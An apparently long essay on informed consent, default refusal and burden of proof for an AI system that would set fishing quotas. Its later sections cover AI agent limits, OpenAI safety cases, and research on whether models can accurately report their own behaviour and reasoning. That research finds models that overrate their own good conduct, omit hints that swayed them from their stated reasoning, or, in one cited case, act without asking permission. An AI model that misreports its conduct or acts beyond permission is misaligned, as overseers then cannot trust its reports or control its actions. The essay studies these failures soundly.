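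A week later the authorities told the team to suspend all its work, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that the project was over. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reports that officials had sealed the buildings housing the mosquitoes and would destroy the remaining samples. A coalition of Burkinabè groups had strongly criticised the release, but the ministry did not clearly state its reasons, according to Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) places the decision among other moves by the military government against non-governmental organisations. It would therefore be rash to treat the decision as a finding about safety.

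The stages were well designed for learning, because each experiment could do only a little more than the one before. But however carefully they are studied, sterile males can show how far a mosquito flies, but not how a gene that spreads by itself behaves after many generations. Even if a gene drive were first released in a single village, it could spread further, and that village's agreement could not cover everywhere the mosquitoes might reach. The quota system is easier to contain because the company can switch it off, but a pilot of one version would similarly give only limited evidence about a system that keeps changing.

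A military government ended the project after thirteen years of work, so past investment does not always make an experiment unstoppable. However, a small council facing a large company has much less power than that government had. Target Malaria says the villages agreed to the release but does not mention them having any part in the decision to stop. The team had only a week to study the released mosquitoes before it had to suspend its work. If a pilot can end suddenly, someone needs the authority and the money to keep measuring afterwards.

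### The fishing pilot in Sanikiluaq

The real case closest to the fishery is a 2021 pilot in Sanikiluaq, an Inuit community in Nunavut, Canada. PolArctic, an Alaska Native-owned data company, built a model that combined Inuit knowledge of the coast with satellite images and scientific records. The model mapped places likely to have more scallops, clams and seaweed. The funders included Qikiqtaaluk Corporation, an Inuit-owned development company.

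The project needed less information to justify it than the quota system would. The model only gave advice on where to fish, which nobody had to follow, and did not limit anyone's catch. The project also needed little new fieldwork, which suited a community living through the pandemic.

The accounts of the pilot give few details about consent. *Defending Rights on AI, Shaping Future for Indigenous Peoples* (2025), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, presents the pilot as an example of AI used with free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), but does not describe who consented, when, or what they had been told. In *Blending Indigenous Knowledge and artificial intelligence to enable adaptation*, PolArctic's chief executive, Canavera, writes that the company used the local data "with permission from the community", but permission to use data is narrower than consent to a project and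 its possible effects.

According to the company's announcement, PolArctic (2022), the data came from interviews that the Government of Nunavut had collected for an inventory of coastal resources. People who told an official where they found clams may not have expected anyone to use their answers in a model for finding commercial fishing sites. They may have welcomed this use, and the permission may have covered it, but the announcement does not discuss either possibility. It also mentions no measure of harm or rule for stopping.

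FAO says the pilot located "previously undiscovered fishing locations". PolArctic was more careful and described sites "likely to contain" higher concentrations. The difference matters because a likely site is a prediction until someone checks it. Separate fieldwork could help check these predictions. WWF-Canada's *Working with a Nunavut island community to build a sustainable ‘blue economy’* describes sampling and underwater video surveys in Sanikiluaq, some of them with the local Hunters and Trappers Association.

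Even a perfect map would leave out most of what the community would need to know before approving a commercial fishery, such as whether commercial boats would deplete the places where families gather their own food. The Government of Canada's *Small-scale Fisheries Development in Nunavut* describes a $335,617 grant for a slower approach in Sanikiluaq and two other communities. The approach includes stock surveys in the first year, and work on harvest levels and markets.

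The map is also hard to take back. Even if the community ignores it, outsiders will still know where the scallops are. Canavera suggests that the information could help the community decide where to put shipping routes, sewage outlets and processing plants, which would be much larger steps than looking at a map. PolArctic also announced that the approach could be repeated across Nunavut, because similar interviews exist for most communities. A pilot that required little of Sanikiluaq therefore became an argument for using the model elsewhere, although almost all the evidence that the pilot succeeded comes from the developer, its funders and a supportive UN agency.

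### Keeping the later decision open

The Collingridge dilemma applies to every pilot, because the longer a pilot runs, the more people learn from it and the harder it is to end. By the time the results arrive, the company may have hired local staff, the crews may have bought equipment, and the old quota committee may have stopped meeting. The council's vote would then come too late to make much difference. Three conditions can reduce this danger.

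The council and the company need a stopping rule before the pilot starts. Some events should end it at once, such as a quota that exceeds the people's own limit. For other mistakes, the pilot could stop at the fourth seriously wrong quota among the 300. If the true rate of such quotas were 0.5 per cent, the best in the company's forecast, this rule would stop the pilot unnecessarily about 7 per cent of the time. If it were 2 per cent, the worst in the forecast, the pilot would be stopped about 85 per cent of the time. The council should also be able to stop the pilot without giving a reason, and the company should pay for the adviser to keep measuring after a stop. The pilot should end on the agreed date unless there is a vote to extend it.

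The people should also control what the pilot measures. Developers naturally measure what they need to know. At Bana the team counted and tracked mosquitoes, and in Sanikiluaq the model searched for shellfish. The fishery company would probably report total landings and the number of complaints. The people might care more about how many families still share a crew, what the deckhands earned, and whether disputes went to the old committee or to an app. Someone has to record these things before the pilot as well, or nobody can tell what changed. The adviser should hold the results, and the contract should let her publish them whether or not the company likes them.

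Refusing the system must be no harder for the people after the pilot than before it. If each of the ten boats needs a $4,000 tracking device, the company should buy the devices and remove them if the council says no. The skippers should keep working out quotas for those ten boats alongside the system, so that they can take over again the day after a refusal. If the pilot crews earn an extra $5,000 each and would lose it on refusal, the council can't say no without taking money from ten families. A fixed payment for taking part, whatever the council later decides, avoids this.

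For the same reason, the company should not offer a discount that expires when the pilot does, since that would penalise a council for waiting for results from other ports. Nor should it require the council to promise, as a condition of the pilot, to adopt the system if the results are good. A council that made this promise would be voting on the full system before any of the pilot's 300 decisions had been made.

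## Who must prove what, and whether the default is refusal

The council and the company need to agree on how to handle the questions a pilot leaves open. The phrase "burden of proof" combines three matters: who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be (the standard of proof), and what happens if it falls short (the default). A rule can settle one of these without settling the others.

| Setting | Who must produce evidence | How strong it must be | If it falls short |
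|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | The prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt | The defendant goes free |
| Civil claim for damages | The person claiming | More likely than not | Nobody pays |
| New drug in the United States | The manufacturer | Controlled studies of safety and benefit | The drug stays off the market |
| Dietary supplement in the United States | Mostly the regulator | Evidence that the product is unsafe | The product stays on sale |

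Companies can sell an unstudied supplement but not an unstudied drug, even though the two may be equally dangerous. Under default refusal, the proposed quota system would be like the drug and would count as refused until the people had adequate information about it.

The UN texts on free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) are vague about who must supply that information. Participants at the 2005 United Nations workshop asked who should be responsible for impact assessments but did not agree on an answer. They also heard that a draft World Bank policy made the Bank's own staff, instead of the borrowing government, responsible for showing that a project had broad community support. This still let an outsider prove the community's support, when the community could show it by voting.

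The affected people can also produce the evidence. In Russia's Yamal-Nenets district, an association of Indigenous peoples commissioned academic experts to study a gas exploration project. The experts concluded that it would harm the community, and Gazprom stopped exploring. The workshop report presents this as a success, but the association had to find the experts first. In the fishery, the company should pay for the studies because it wants the contract and holds most of the files. The affected people should choose who carries them out.

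### Weak and strong precaution

Versions of the precautionary principle also differ on these three matters. Governments adopted a weak version in 1992 as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. Under Principle 15, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. This lowers the standard of proof for anyone who wants to regulate, but it does not forbid any activity or require whoever proposes one to prove anything.

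Under the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, anyone proposing an activity that is likely to pose a significant risk to nature must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. The default is refusal, because the activity should not go ahead if people do not fully understand its potential harm.

On the coast, the weak version of the precautionary principle would let the council halt the system after a few suspicious quotas, without first proving that the software caused them. The strong version would keep the system from starting. Read literally, it would do so permanently, because nobody will fully understand how families will respond. Anyone defending it therefore needs a standard below full understanding, which the principle does not supply. The 2005 workshop called for impact assessments to respect "the precautionary principle" without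 specifying which version it meant.

### *Saramaka v. Suriname*

The Saramaka are a people in Suriname whose ancestors escaped from slavery. Between 1997 and 2004, the government granted at least four logging concessions and several mining concessions on their territory, claiming that the state owned all the land and resources. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that the Saramaka have property rights in the land and in the resources they have traditionally used and need for their way of life.

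A state may restrict these rights by law if the restriction is necessary and proportionate, serves a legitimate aim, and does not deny the Saramaka's survival as a people. To protect that survival, the court required that the Saramaka participate effectively in decisions about any development plan and receive a reasonable share of the benefits. It also barred the state from granting any concession "unless and until" independent and technically capable bodies have assessed its environmental and social impact.

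For large projects with a major impact, the state must obtain the people's free, prior and informed consent, not just their participation. In support, the court quoted a UN special rapporteur, who wrote that such projects bring profound changes that the responsible authorities often do not understand, "much less" foresee. The court thus treated poor foresight as part of the case for requiring consent. This is nearly the opposite of what a company might argue, that asking for informed consent is pointless if nobody can predict its system's effects.

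The evidence in the case shows why it matters who makes the assessment. A district commissioner testified that officials consulted the Saramaka only if an area contained sacred sites, cemeteries or farm plots. The government also argued that the concessions had not affected traditional interests, although it had made no prior assessment. Officials had taken a lack of reports to mean that there were no effects. But an expert's map showed that the Saramaka used the concession areas extensively for hunting, fishing and gathering, and witnesses described blocked creeks and flooded forest.

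The judgment sets out in detail who must act and what happens if they don't, but it gives little guidance on how good the assessment has to be. It also makes the duty to obtain consent depend on the size of the impact, which may be unknown. The state could avoid the duty if it were allowed to classify the quota system as minor before anyone had studied it. In a later judgment interpreting the first, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights referred to large-scale projects that "could affect the integrity" of the people's lands and resources. The word "could" helps the coastal people, because a system that sets every boat's quota plainly could have a major effect, even if its actual effect turns out to be small.

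A good default also gives little protection if nobody enforces it. MacKay (2018) describes Suriname's "protracted non-compliance" with the judgment. A contract that lets the council's own staff switch the software off would protect the coastal people faster than a court would.

### What waiting a year is worth

Default refusal delays adoption, which forgoes any benefits the system would have brought in the meantime. Suppose that adopting the quota system now would bring 50 units of benefit, 10 of them in the first year, but that there is a probability *p* that it would also cause an irreversible loss of 100 units. The expected value of adopting now is then 50 − 100*p*.

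The council could instead wait a year, learn for certain whether the loss would occur, and adopt the system only if it would not. Waiting gives up the first year's 10 units, so it is worth 40(1 − *p*). This is better than adopting now if 40 − 40*p* > 50 − 100*p*, which means *p* is greater than 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

| Probability of the loss | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 38 |
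| 1/6 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 24 |

If the council had to choose between adopting the system now and never adopting it, it should adopt whenever *p* is below 1/2. If it can wait and learn more before deciding, it should adopt now only when *p* is below 1/6. When *p* is 0.3, adopting now is worth 20 units on average, but waiting is worth 28.

The limit also depends on the size of the possible loss. If the loss is *L*, waiting is better when *p* exceeds 10/(*L* − 40). A loss of 1,000 lowers the limit to about 1 per cent, so the company would need much stronger evidence of safety to justify going ahead at once. The council can use this formula to set a standard of proof that fits the stakes.

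Under deep uncertainty, the calculation may not show whether to adopt now or wait. Suppose the company and the council's adviser agree only that *p* lies between 0.05 and 0.4. Adopting now is better at one end of the range and waiting is better at the other, and there is no particular reason to think the midpoint is right.

The burden of proof then decides the outcome. If the company must show that *p* is below 1/6, it fails, and the council waits. If opponents must show that *p* is above 1/6, they fail on the same evidence, and the system goes ahead. Who bears the burden matters little when the evidence is good, but it may be decisive for a new AI system.

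A cautious decision rule can also break the tie. Waiting has the better worst case here, 24 against 10. It also has the smaller possible regret, because the most the council could lose by wrongly waiting is 7 units, compared with 14 for wrongly adopting. But these two rules can favor different choices. If the range were 0.01 to 0.2, waiting would still have the better worst case, 32 against 30, but adopting would have the smaller possible regret, 2 units against 9.4. Someone would then have to choose between the rules on other grounds.

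All of this assumes that the council learns something by waiting. If it learns nothing, it faces the same gamble a year later with 10 fewer units to gain. Adopting is then worth 40 − 100*p*, which is always worse than adopting at the start. If the gamble was bad, the council could have refused it then.

Most delays fall somewhere in between. Suppose the year has a probability *q* of revealing the truth, and otherwise the council learns nothing. As long as *p* is no higher than 0.4, waiting is better only if *q* exceeds 1/(6*p*). If *p* is 0.3, for example, *q* must be at least 56 per cent. The council should therefore ask what anyone will do during the delay, because the year is wasted if the company plans to come back next January with the same table of unknowns.

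Short studies are much easier to justify. If the benefits arrive evenly through the year, a six-week delay loses about 1.2 units of benefit, and a six-week study that settled the question would be worth doing whenever *p* was above about 2.3 per cent. Few studies settle a question so completely, but a company that refuses to run a six-week study needs to be very sure that its system is safe.

Another problem with waiting for evidence from elsewhere is that everyone may wait. If a dozen ports do this, none of them learns anything about how families respond to the system, and all of them lose a year of benefits, even though each is acting sensibly. They could agree that one port will go first and the others will share its losses, but the people of that port would have to consent.

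### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle offers no guidance because it forbids everything. Refusing a technology also carries risks. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until it is proven safe may be responsible for the deaths of patients the drug would have saved. If the principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving the drug and refusing it.

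Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to fear losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they fear new dangers more than familiar ones. A spectacular software error might frighten people on the coast more than slow overfishing under the present rules, even if overfishing is more likely to ruin them.

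The objection affects the calculation above, which scored refusing the system forever at zero, as though nothing would go wrong without it. Suppose that during the year of waiting there is a 20 per cent chance of an overfishing loss of 60 units that adopting now would prevent. Waiting is then worth 12 units less, and the value of *p* above which it is better rises from 17 to about 37 per cent. A council that left out this loss would wrongly choose to wait whenever *p* was between those two values.

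Defenders of default refusal can reply that a default assigns authority and isn't a prediction. The presumption of innocence determines what a court may do to defendants before the prosecution has proved its case, whether or not most defendants are innocent. Default refusal likewise determines what the company may do before the people agree. It doesn't imply that the fishery is safer without the system, and the council can still decide that the overfishing is worse and vote yes.

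I think this reply succeeds against Sunstein's main point, because his argument is about a principle for what a decision-maker should choose. A rule about who decides doesn't choose between the options, so it can't forbid both. Sunstein also accepts some precaution against catastrophic and irreversible harm, so he need not object to a council that delays for a year, despite the drawbacks, to keep its options open.

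But the reply works only if the people the default is meant to protect control it. Suppose the council has looked at the unknowns, knows that the stocks are falling, and votes to try the system. If a court then rules that the council was not informed enough and treats its yes as a no, the default has taken the decision away from those people. The council should be able to invoke the default, as should members with a complaint about how it reached its decision, but the company's competitors should not. Whether a refusal must also be informed is a separate question.

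A default can also favour whoever created the existing situation. If the company launched its system last year without asking, and the council must now vote to remove it, a tied vote keeps the system running. The default should be the last arrangement that the people approved.

### Default refusal as a rule for AI agents

A council can apply default refusal to one proposal at a time. It is much harder to build default refusal into an AI agent as a hard constraint, a rule the agent may not break whatever the benefits. If "not yet informed" counts as "no consent", and the agent may not act without consent, it can do almost nothing.

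Suppose the agent that runs the company's side of the fishery takes 400 small actions a day, such as ordering ice, changing delivery times and telling skippers about the weather. Each action affects somebody, and none has fully predictable consequences. A late delivery might lead a buyer to cancel an order, which might cost a deckhand a week's pay. If the council's adviser spent two minutes on each action, she would work more than 13 hours a day and still be poorly informed about most of them.

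The rule could stop the agent from even asking for consent. A message to the council about a possible closure might leak and send boats racing to the fishing ground before it shuts. So the agent would need the council's informed consent to send the message meant to inform the council. Doing nothing would not avoid the problem, because if the agent already manages closures, leaving a ground open also has effects.

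A looser rule is also risky, because agents may not ask even when they should. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model would proceed with a task without asking the user for permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Such an agent needs a firm rule about when to stop, but the rule must still leave it some action it can take.

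People could therefore refuse by default only those actions that cross a limit. The limit might depend on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, or whose interests the action affects.

| Limit | The agent must ask before | What the limit misses | Who is best placed to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Any step that could cost one boat more than $500 | Many small losses to the same boat | The crews, who know what a loss means to a family |
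| Irreversibility | Opening a spawning ground | Harm that someone could undo but nobody does | The people's biologists and older skippers |
| Interests touched | Changing who may fish, or passing on a name from the catch records | Serious harm to something that nobody put on the list | The council, which writes the list |

A severity limit depends heavily on who sets it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The coast's 60 boats each earn $3,000 a week, or about $9.4 million a year in total. Even $100 billion would be more than 10,000 years of that income, so the complete ruin of the fishery would fall far short of the limit. OpenAI says that its other protections cover many lesser harms and that it set the threshold high to focus attention on the worst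 risks. That is reasonable for a company thinking about global catastrophe, but a people can lose its whole livelihood without reaching such a limit.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Irremediable harm deserves priority, but requiring that a risk be measurable makes it harder to prioritize the most unpredictable effects, which nobody can yet measure. OpenAI partly addresses this with a separate list of areas that need more research. The criteria may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

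Irreversibility is a better guide for a small community because it doesn't depend on population size. However, every action is irreversible in some sense. A skipper can't get back a lost morning, for example. The rule therefore needs to define "reversible", perhaps as meaning that someone can restore the earlier position within two days at the company's expense. Small reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change, so the adviser should review each month's actions by the agent together as well as individually.

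A limit based on interests fits FPIC best, because some decisions belong to the people even if nobody gets hurt. An agent that moved a boundary between two families' fishing grounds might increase everyone's catch and still have no right to move it. The danger is that outsiders will write the list of protected interests. Suriname's officials listed sacred sites, cemeteries and farm plots, but left out most of what the Saramaka did in the forest.

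I would combine the limits. The agent could act alone if the action cost no boat more than $500, could be undone within two days, and touched nothing on the council's list. If the agent couldn't tell whether an action met these conditions, it should ask. Even if only one action in 100 crossed a limit, the agent would ask four times a day, or almost 1,500 times a year. The council could not vote on all of these, so it would need to let a duty officer decide routine cases and keep the larger ones for itself.

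The council should also choose in advance what the agent does while it waits for an answer. For quotas, the agent could keep the last approved figure. For a fuel spill, it might close the ground for six hours and call the duty officer, since waiting for a vote could do more damage than the closure. The council would have consented to that response before the emergency, when members had time to discuss it.

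### Safety cases and the people they leave out

AI developers have begun to accept a burden of proof in the form of safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to the most advanced AI models, arguing that their developers should be able to explain why the systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

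On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

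Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer must produce the evidence that a training run is safe. The proposal also contains a form of default refusal. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time. The standard of proof is the least developed part, since "acceptably safe" depends on what the reviewers will accept.

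OpenAI had already accepted some delay in August, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold and used smaller runs to gather more evidence about how its models behaved, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In the calculation above, waiting is worthwhile because it allows this kind of learning.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the September guidelines covered only this kind of training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process OpenAI had introduced, and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to public release. At the end of that month, OpenAI proposed that developers everywhere be required to show sufficient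 safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

A safety case can still persuade its own writers too easily. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that asking people to argue that a system is safe may encourage motivated reasoning. It also quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who expects safety cases to be useful mainly because they make researchers think more clearly. He gives the example of a fault too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. On the coast, the company could pay the people's adviser to write the best case against its safety case, so that the council could read both.

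The larger gap is that the guidelines do not give affected communities notice of a safety case, a chance to contest it, or a veto. OpenAI's reviewers are its own managers and safety group, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. OpenAI also supports independent evaluation, but independent evaluators do not represent the people who will live with a system.

This omission is partly defensible for a training run. A run inside a sealed computer system does not affect anyone's fishing grounds, and no developer could ask every community on earth before starting one. The seal can fail, as Hugging Face discovered, but the remedy is better containment and compensation. The omission is harder to defend when a model is about to start making decisions in a particular place. "Acceptably safe" then has to mean acceptable to someone, and a manager in San Francisco cannot know what losing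 a shared crew would mean to two families on the coast.

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's position that whether to let AI systems improve themselves without human involvement should depend partly on "informed democratic choices". That would give the coastal people a tiny share of a national vote on the technology in general, but no separate say on whether AI sets their quotas.

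## Whether an AI system can inform people about its own effects

A company may offer the AI system itself as a source of evidence about its effects. Suppose the fishery company puts an assistant on every skipper's phone. Anyone can ask it, at any hour and in the people's own language, how the quota system will affect small boats. The council then has to decide how much to rely on the answers.

A self-report is an AI system's own statement about its behaviour, its reasons or its likely effects. Much of what the assistant tells people would be a description of another system rather than a self-report. If the program that sets the quotas only turns catch records into numbers, it cannot answer questions, so the assistant, a separate language model, describes it from whatever files the company supplied. People can ask the AI agent that runs the company's side of the fishery about its own conduct,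 so those answers would be self-reports.

They might ask it three kinds of question, and being good at one does not make a system good at the others.

| Question | Example in the fishery | How someone could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What will it do? | Will the agent ask the council before it closes a ground? | Put it in that situation many times and count |
| Why does it do it? | Why did it close the northern ground in March? | Change the supposed reason and see whether the decision changes |
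| What will follow? | Will families still share crews after five years? | Write the forecast down and wait |

### What the system will do

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a language model has information about its own behaviour that an outsider could not learn from examples. They trained both Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of Llama's behaviour. They then asked both models to predict Llama's responses to a new kind of prompt, such as whether it would answer with an even number. Llama was right 48.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 31.8 per cent. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama could. Extra training examples did not close the gap.

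This ability appeared only after special training, and only for short answers. The models could not reliably predict how long their own replies would be, or whether a film review they wrote would be favourable. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer under pressure, such as when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time. The council would care most about this result because it wants to know whether the agent will keep a ground closed when a manager or an angry skipper objects.

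*Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, studied habits instead of single answers. According to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Betley's team trained models to do things such as write insecure code, and the models could then describe the habit in words like "The code I write is insecure". But *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), by Kutsyk and Zieliński, cites later work showing that this ability is severely limited when a behaviour appears only under a narrow trigger. An agent that obeys the closure rules except when fish prices are very high might describe itself as obeying them.

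Special training can make a model report some of its hidden behaviours. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested an existing adapter, a small trained addition to a model that makes it describe what it has learned. For each behaviour, the adapter produced a true report either every time or never. When it failed, it nearly always described a behaviour that the model did not have. Their own adapter detected all seven behaviours they tried and made roughly half as many false reports, but it requires access to the model and its training data, which the company would have to provide.

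In a broader test, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models predicted their own behaviour poorly. It measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, on such things as lying under pressure and breaking a company's policy, and asked each model how often it would behave in these ways. The correlation between the predicted and measured rates was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking it the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour just as well (0.28), and the average behaviour of other models predicted it much better (0.53).

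Models differed most on a group of tests that included those of whether agents follow a company's policy, so self-knowledge would have been especially useful there, but the correlations on the two policy tests were 0.01 and 0.08. The models' answers were also biased in their own favour, with rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. If the agent tells the council "I would never close a ground without asking you", the council mostly learns how AI assistants are supposed to behave.

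These results may differ from Binder's because the questions were of a different kind. A model can perhaps work out a single short answer internally before it replies. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single computation in a model represents how often it breaks a rule across many situations, so the model has no internal value to report. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, reports that leading models do have privileged access to their own behaviour, though the ability did not transfer easily between tasks or models.

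Questionnaires do only a little better. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models 300 statements about habits typical of AI, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers, and had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the models' answers and the human ratings was 0.09, although the models reported their own wordiness fairly accurately. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models correctly picked their own most common behaviour from a list 50.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

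A model's answers about its own behavior can also be wrong when the question is very specific. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem. The statement changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials with GPT-5.5 and in all ten with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers asked the two models whether the addition would change their answer, both answered no.

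The agent might likewise assure a skipper that a stray remark in his catch report won't affect how it treats him. The council's adviser can check this by submitting the report with and without the remark. Somebody can run a test like this for most questions about behaviour, and the result is better evidence than the system's self-report, which is still useful for suggesting what to test. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) finds that a model's answers about a specific behaviour predict it much better than its answers to broad personality questions do. It warns that the answers may match the model's behaviour within one session but not in later use.

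Training a model to answer questions about itself more accurately creates a further problem if the system changes every quarter. Zeng and colleagues improved models' answers about themselves this way, and Blandfort and Pawar did so for narrow questions. But Blandfort and Pawar found that the training also changed the behaviour in question, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training. With quarterly changes, what a system learned about its own behaviour in January could be out of date by April.

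### Why it does it

A system could predict its decisions perfectly and still give the wrong reasons for them. Researchers have studied this by testing whether models can detect their own internal states and whether their stated reasoning includes what influenced their decisions.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect changes to their own internal activity. He recorded the activity that a concept produces, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that other details in the models' answers may be made up. These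 models are no longer new, and he expects the ability may improve.

Even when a model correctly reports tampering, it may have detected only that something was unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which an ordinary prompt, with no tampering, pushed a model towards a concept. Four openly available models often reported tampering in these trials too. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude versions that Lindsey used, so their result casts doubt on his interpretation without refuting it.

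A model that can tell a skipper what led to a decision is more useful to him than one that can detect a planted concept. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is complete, researchers add a hint to a question, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Researchers at Anthropic ran this test in 2025, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

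Young repeated the test on 498 questions with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best, and a model's training mattered more than its size. A keyword count suggested that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their working notes but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. A skipper who saw only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements, so the council should ask for the working notes as well.

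These percentages are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. A low rate therefore does not prove that a model is hiding its reasons, but it does mean that the council cannot treat a reason's absence from the written account as evidence that the reason played no part.

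A plausible but wrong explanation can be worse than none. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, classifies it as a road sign, and reports that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers would look for the fault in the wrong place. If the fishery agent attributed a closure to low stocks when it had reacted to late paperwork from three boats, the people would spend the spring checking fish stocks instead of dealing with the paperwork.

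The skipper can get an explanation that is easier to check by asking what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. If the agent answers that it would have kept the ground open had those three reports arrived on time, the adviser can mark them as on time and rerun the decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested such explanations by making the suggested change and checking whether the model's answer changed. Larger models did much better, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. An explanation that passes this test may still omit other reasons.

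None of this helps much with an opaque quota program, because the assistant explaining it has no more access to its workings than an outsider. If the company replaced the program with a published formula, the assistant could do the calculation in front of the skipper.

### What will follow in the world

An agent could predict exactly which fishing grounds it would close without being able to predict whether families would go on sharing crews. A model with no information about itself could still forecast the effects of a quota better than anyone on the coast if it had learned from accounts of hundreds of fisheries.

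Forecasting tournaments, which score AI systems and people on the same questions, can show whether a system has general forecasting skill. But the questions usually concern events that many people write about, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill by June, and the answers become known within months. The council is asking about one small fishery over ten years, under a system nobody has used there. The forecast may also affect the outcome. If the assistant tells skippers that small boats will probably fail, some will sell early and make the forecast come true.

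The council therefore needs a record of forecasts about its own coast. Suppose that before the first season the system lists 20 possible harms and gives each a 10 per cent chance. By the end of the season, six have occurred. The Brier score measures how far the forecasts were from what happened. For each harm, it squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it did not, and then it averages the squares. A perfect score is 0. Here it is

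(6 × 0.9² + 14 × 0.1²) ÷ 20 = (4.86 + 0.14) ÷ 20 = 0.25.

| Forecast for the 20 harms | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent for each (the system) | 0.25 |
| 50 per cent for each | 0.25 |
| 20 per cent for each | 0.22 |
| 30 per cent for each | 0.21 |
| 60 per cent for eight harms, including the six that occurred, and 10 per cent for the rest | 0.09 |

The system did no better than someone who gave every harm a 50 per cent chance. It also did worse than a constant forecast of 30 per cent, but nobody could have known before the season that 30 per cent was the right figure. A fairer comparison is with a forecast that somebody made in advance. If the older skippers had written down 20 per cent for every harm, they would have scored 0.22 and beaten the system.

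If the 20 harms are independent and each has a true chance of 10 per cent, six or more would occur only about 1 per cent of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But one hard winter could cause four of them together, which would make the result weaker evidence about the system. The council would need several seasons, or forecasts about unrelated matters, before it could be confident.

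A constant forecast of thirty per cent has the right average but does not help the council decide which harms to guard against. The forecaster in the last row overstated some risks but still gave much more useful advice. The Brier score also counts a closed harbour café and a collapsed stock equally, so the council should look separately at the harms it fears most. The score covers only the harms on the list, so the skippers should help to write that list.

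### What people gain by asking it

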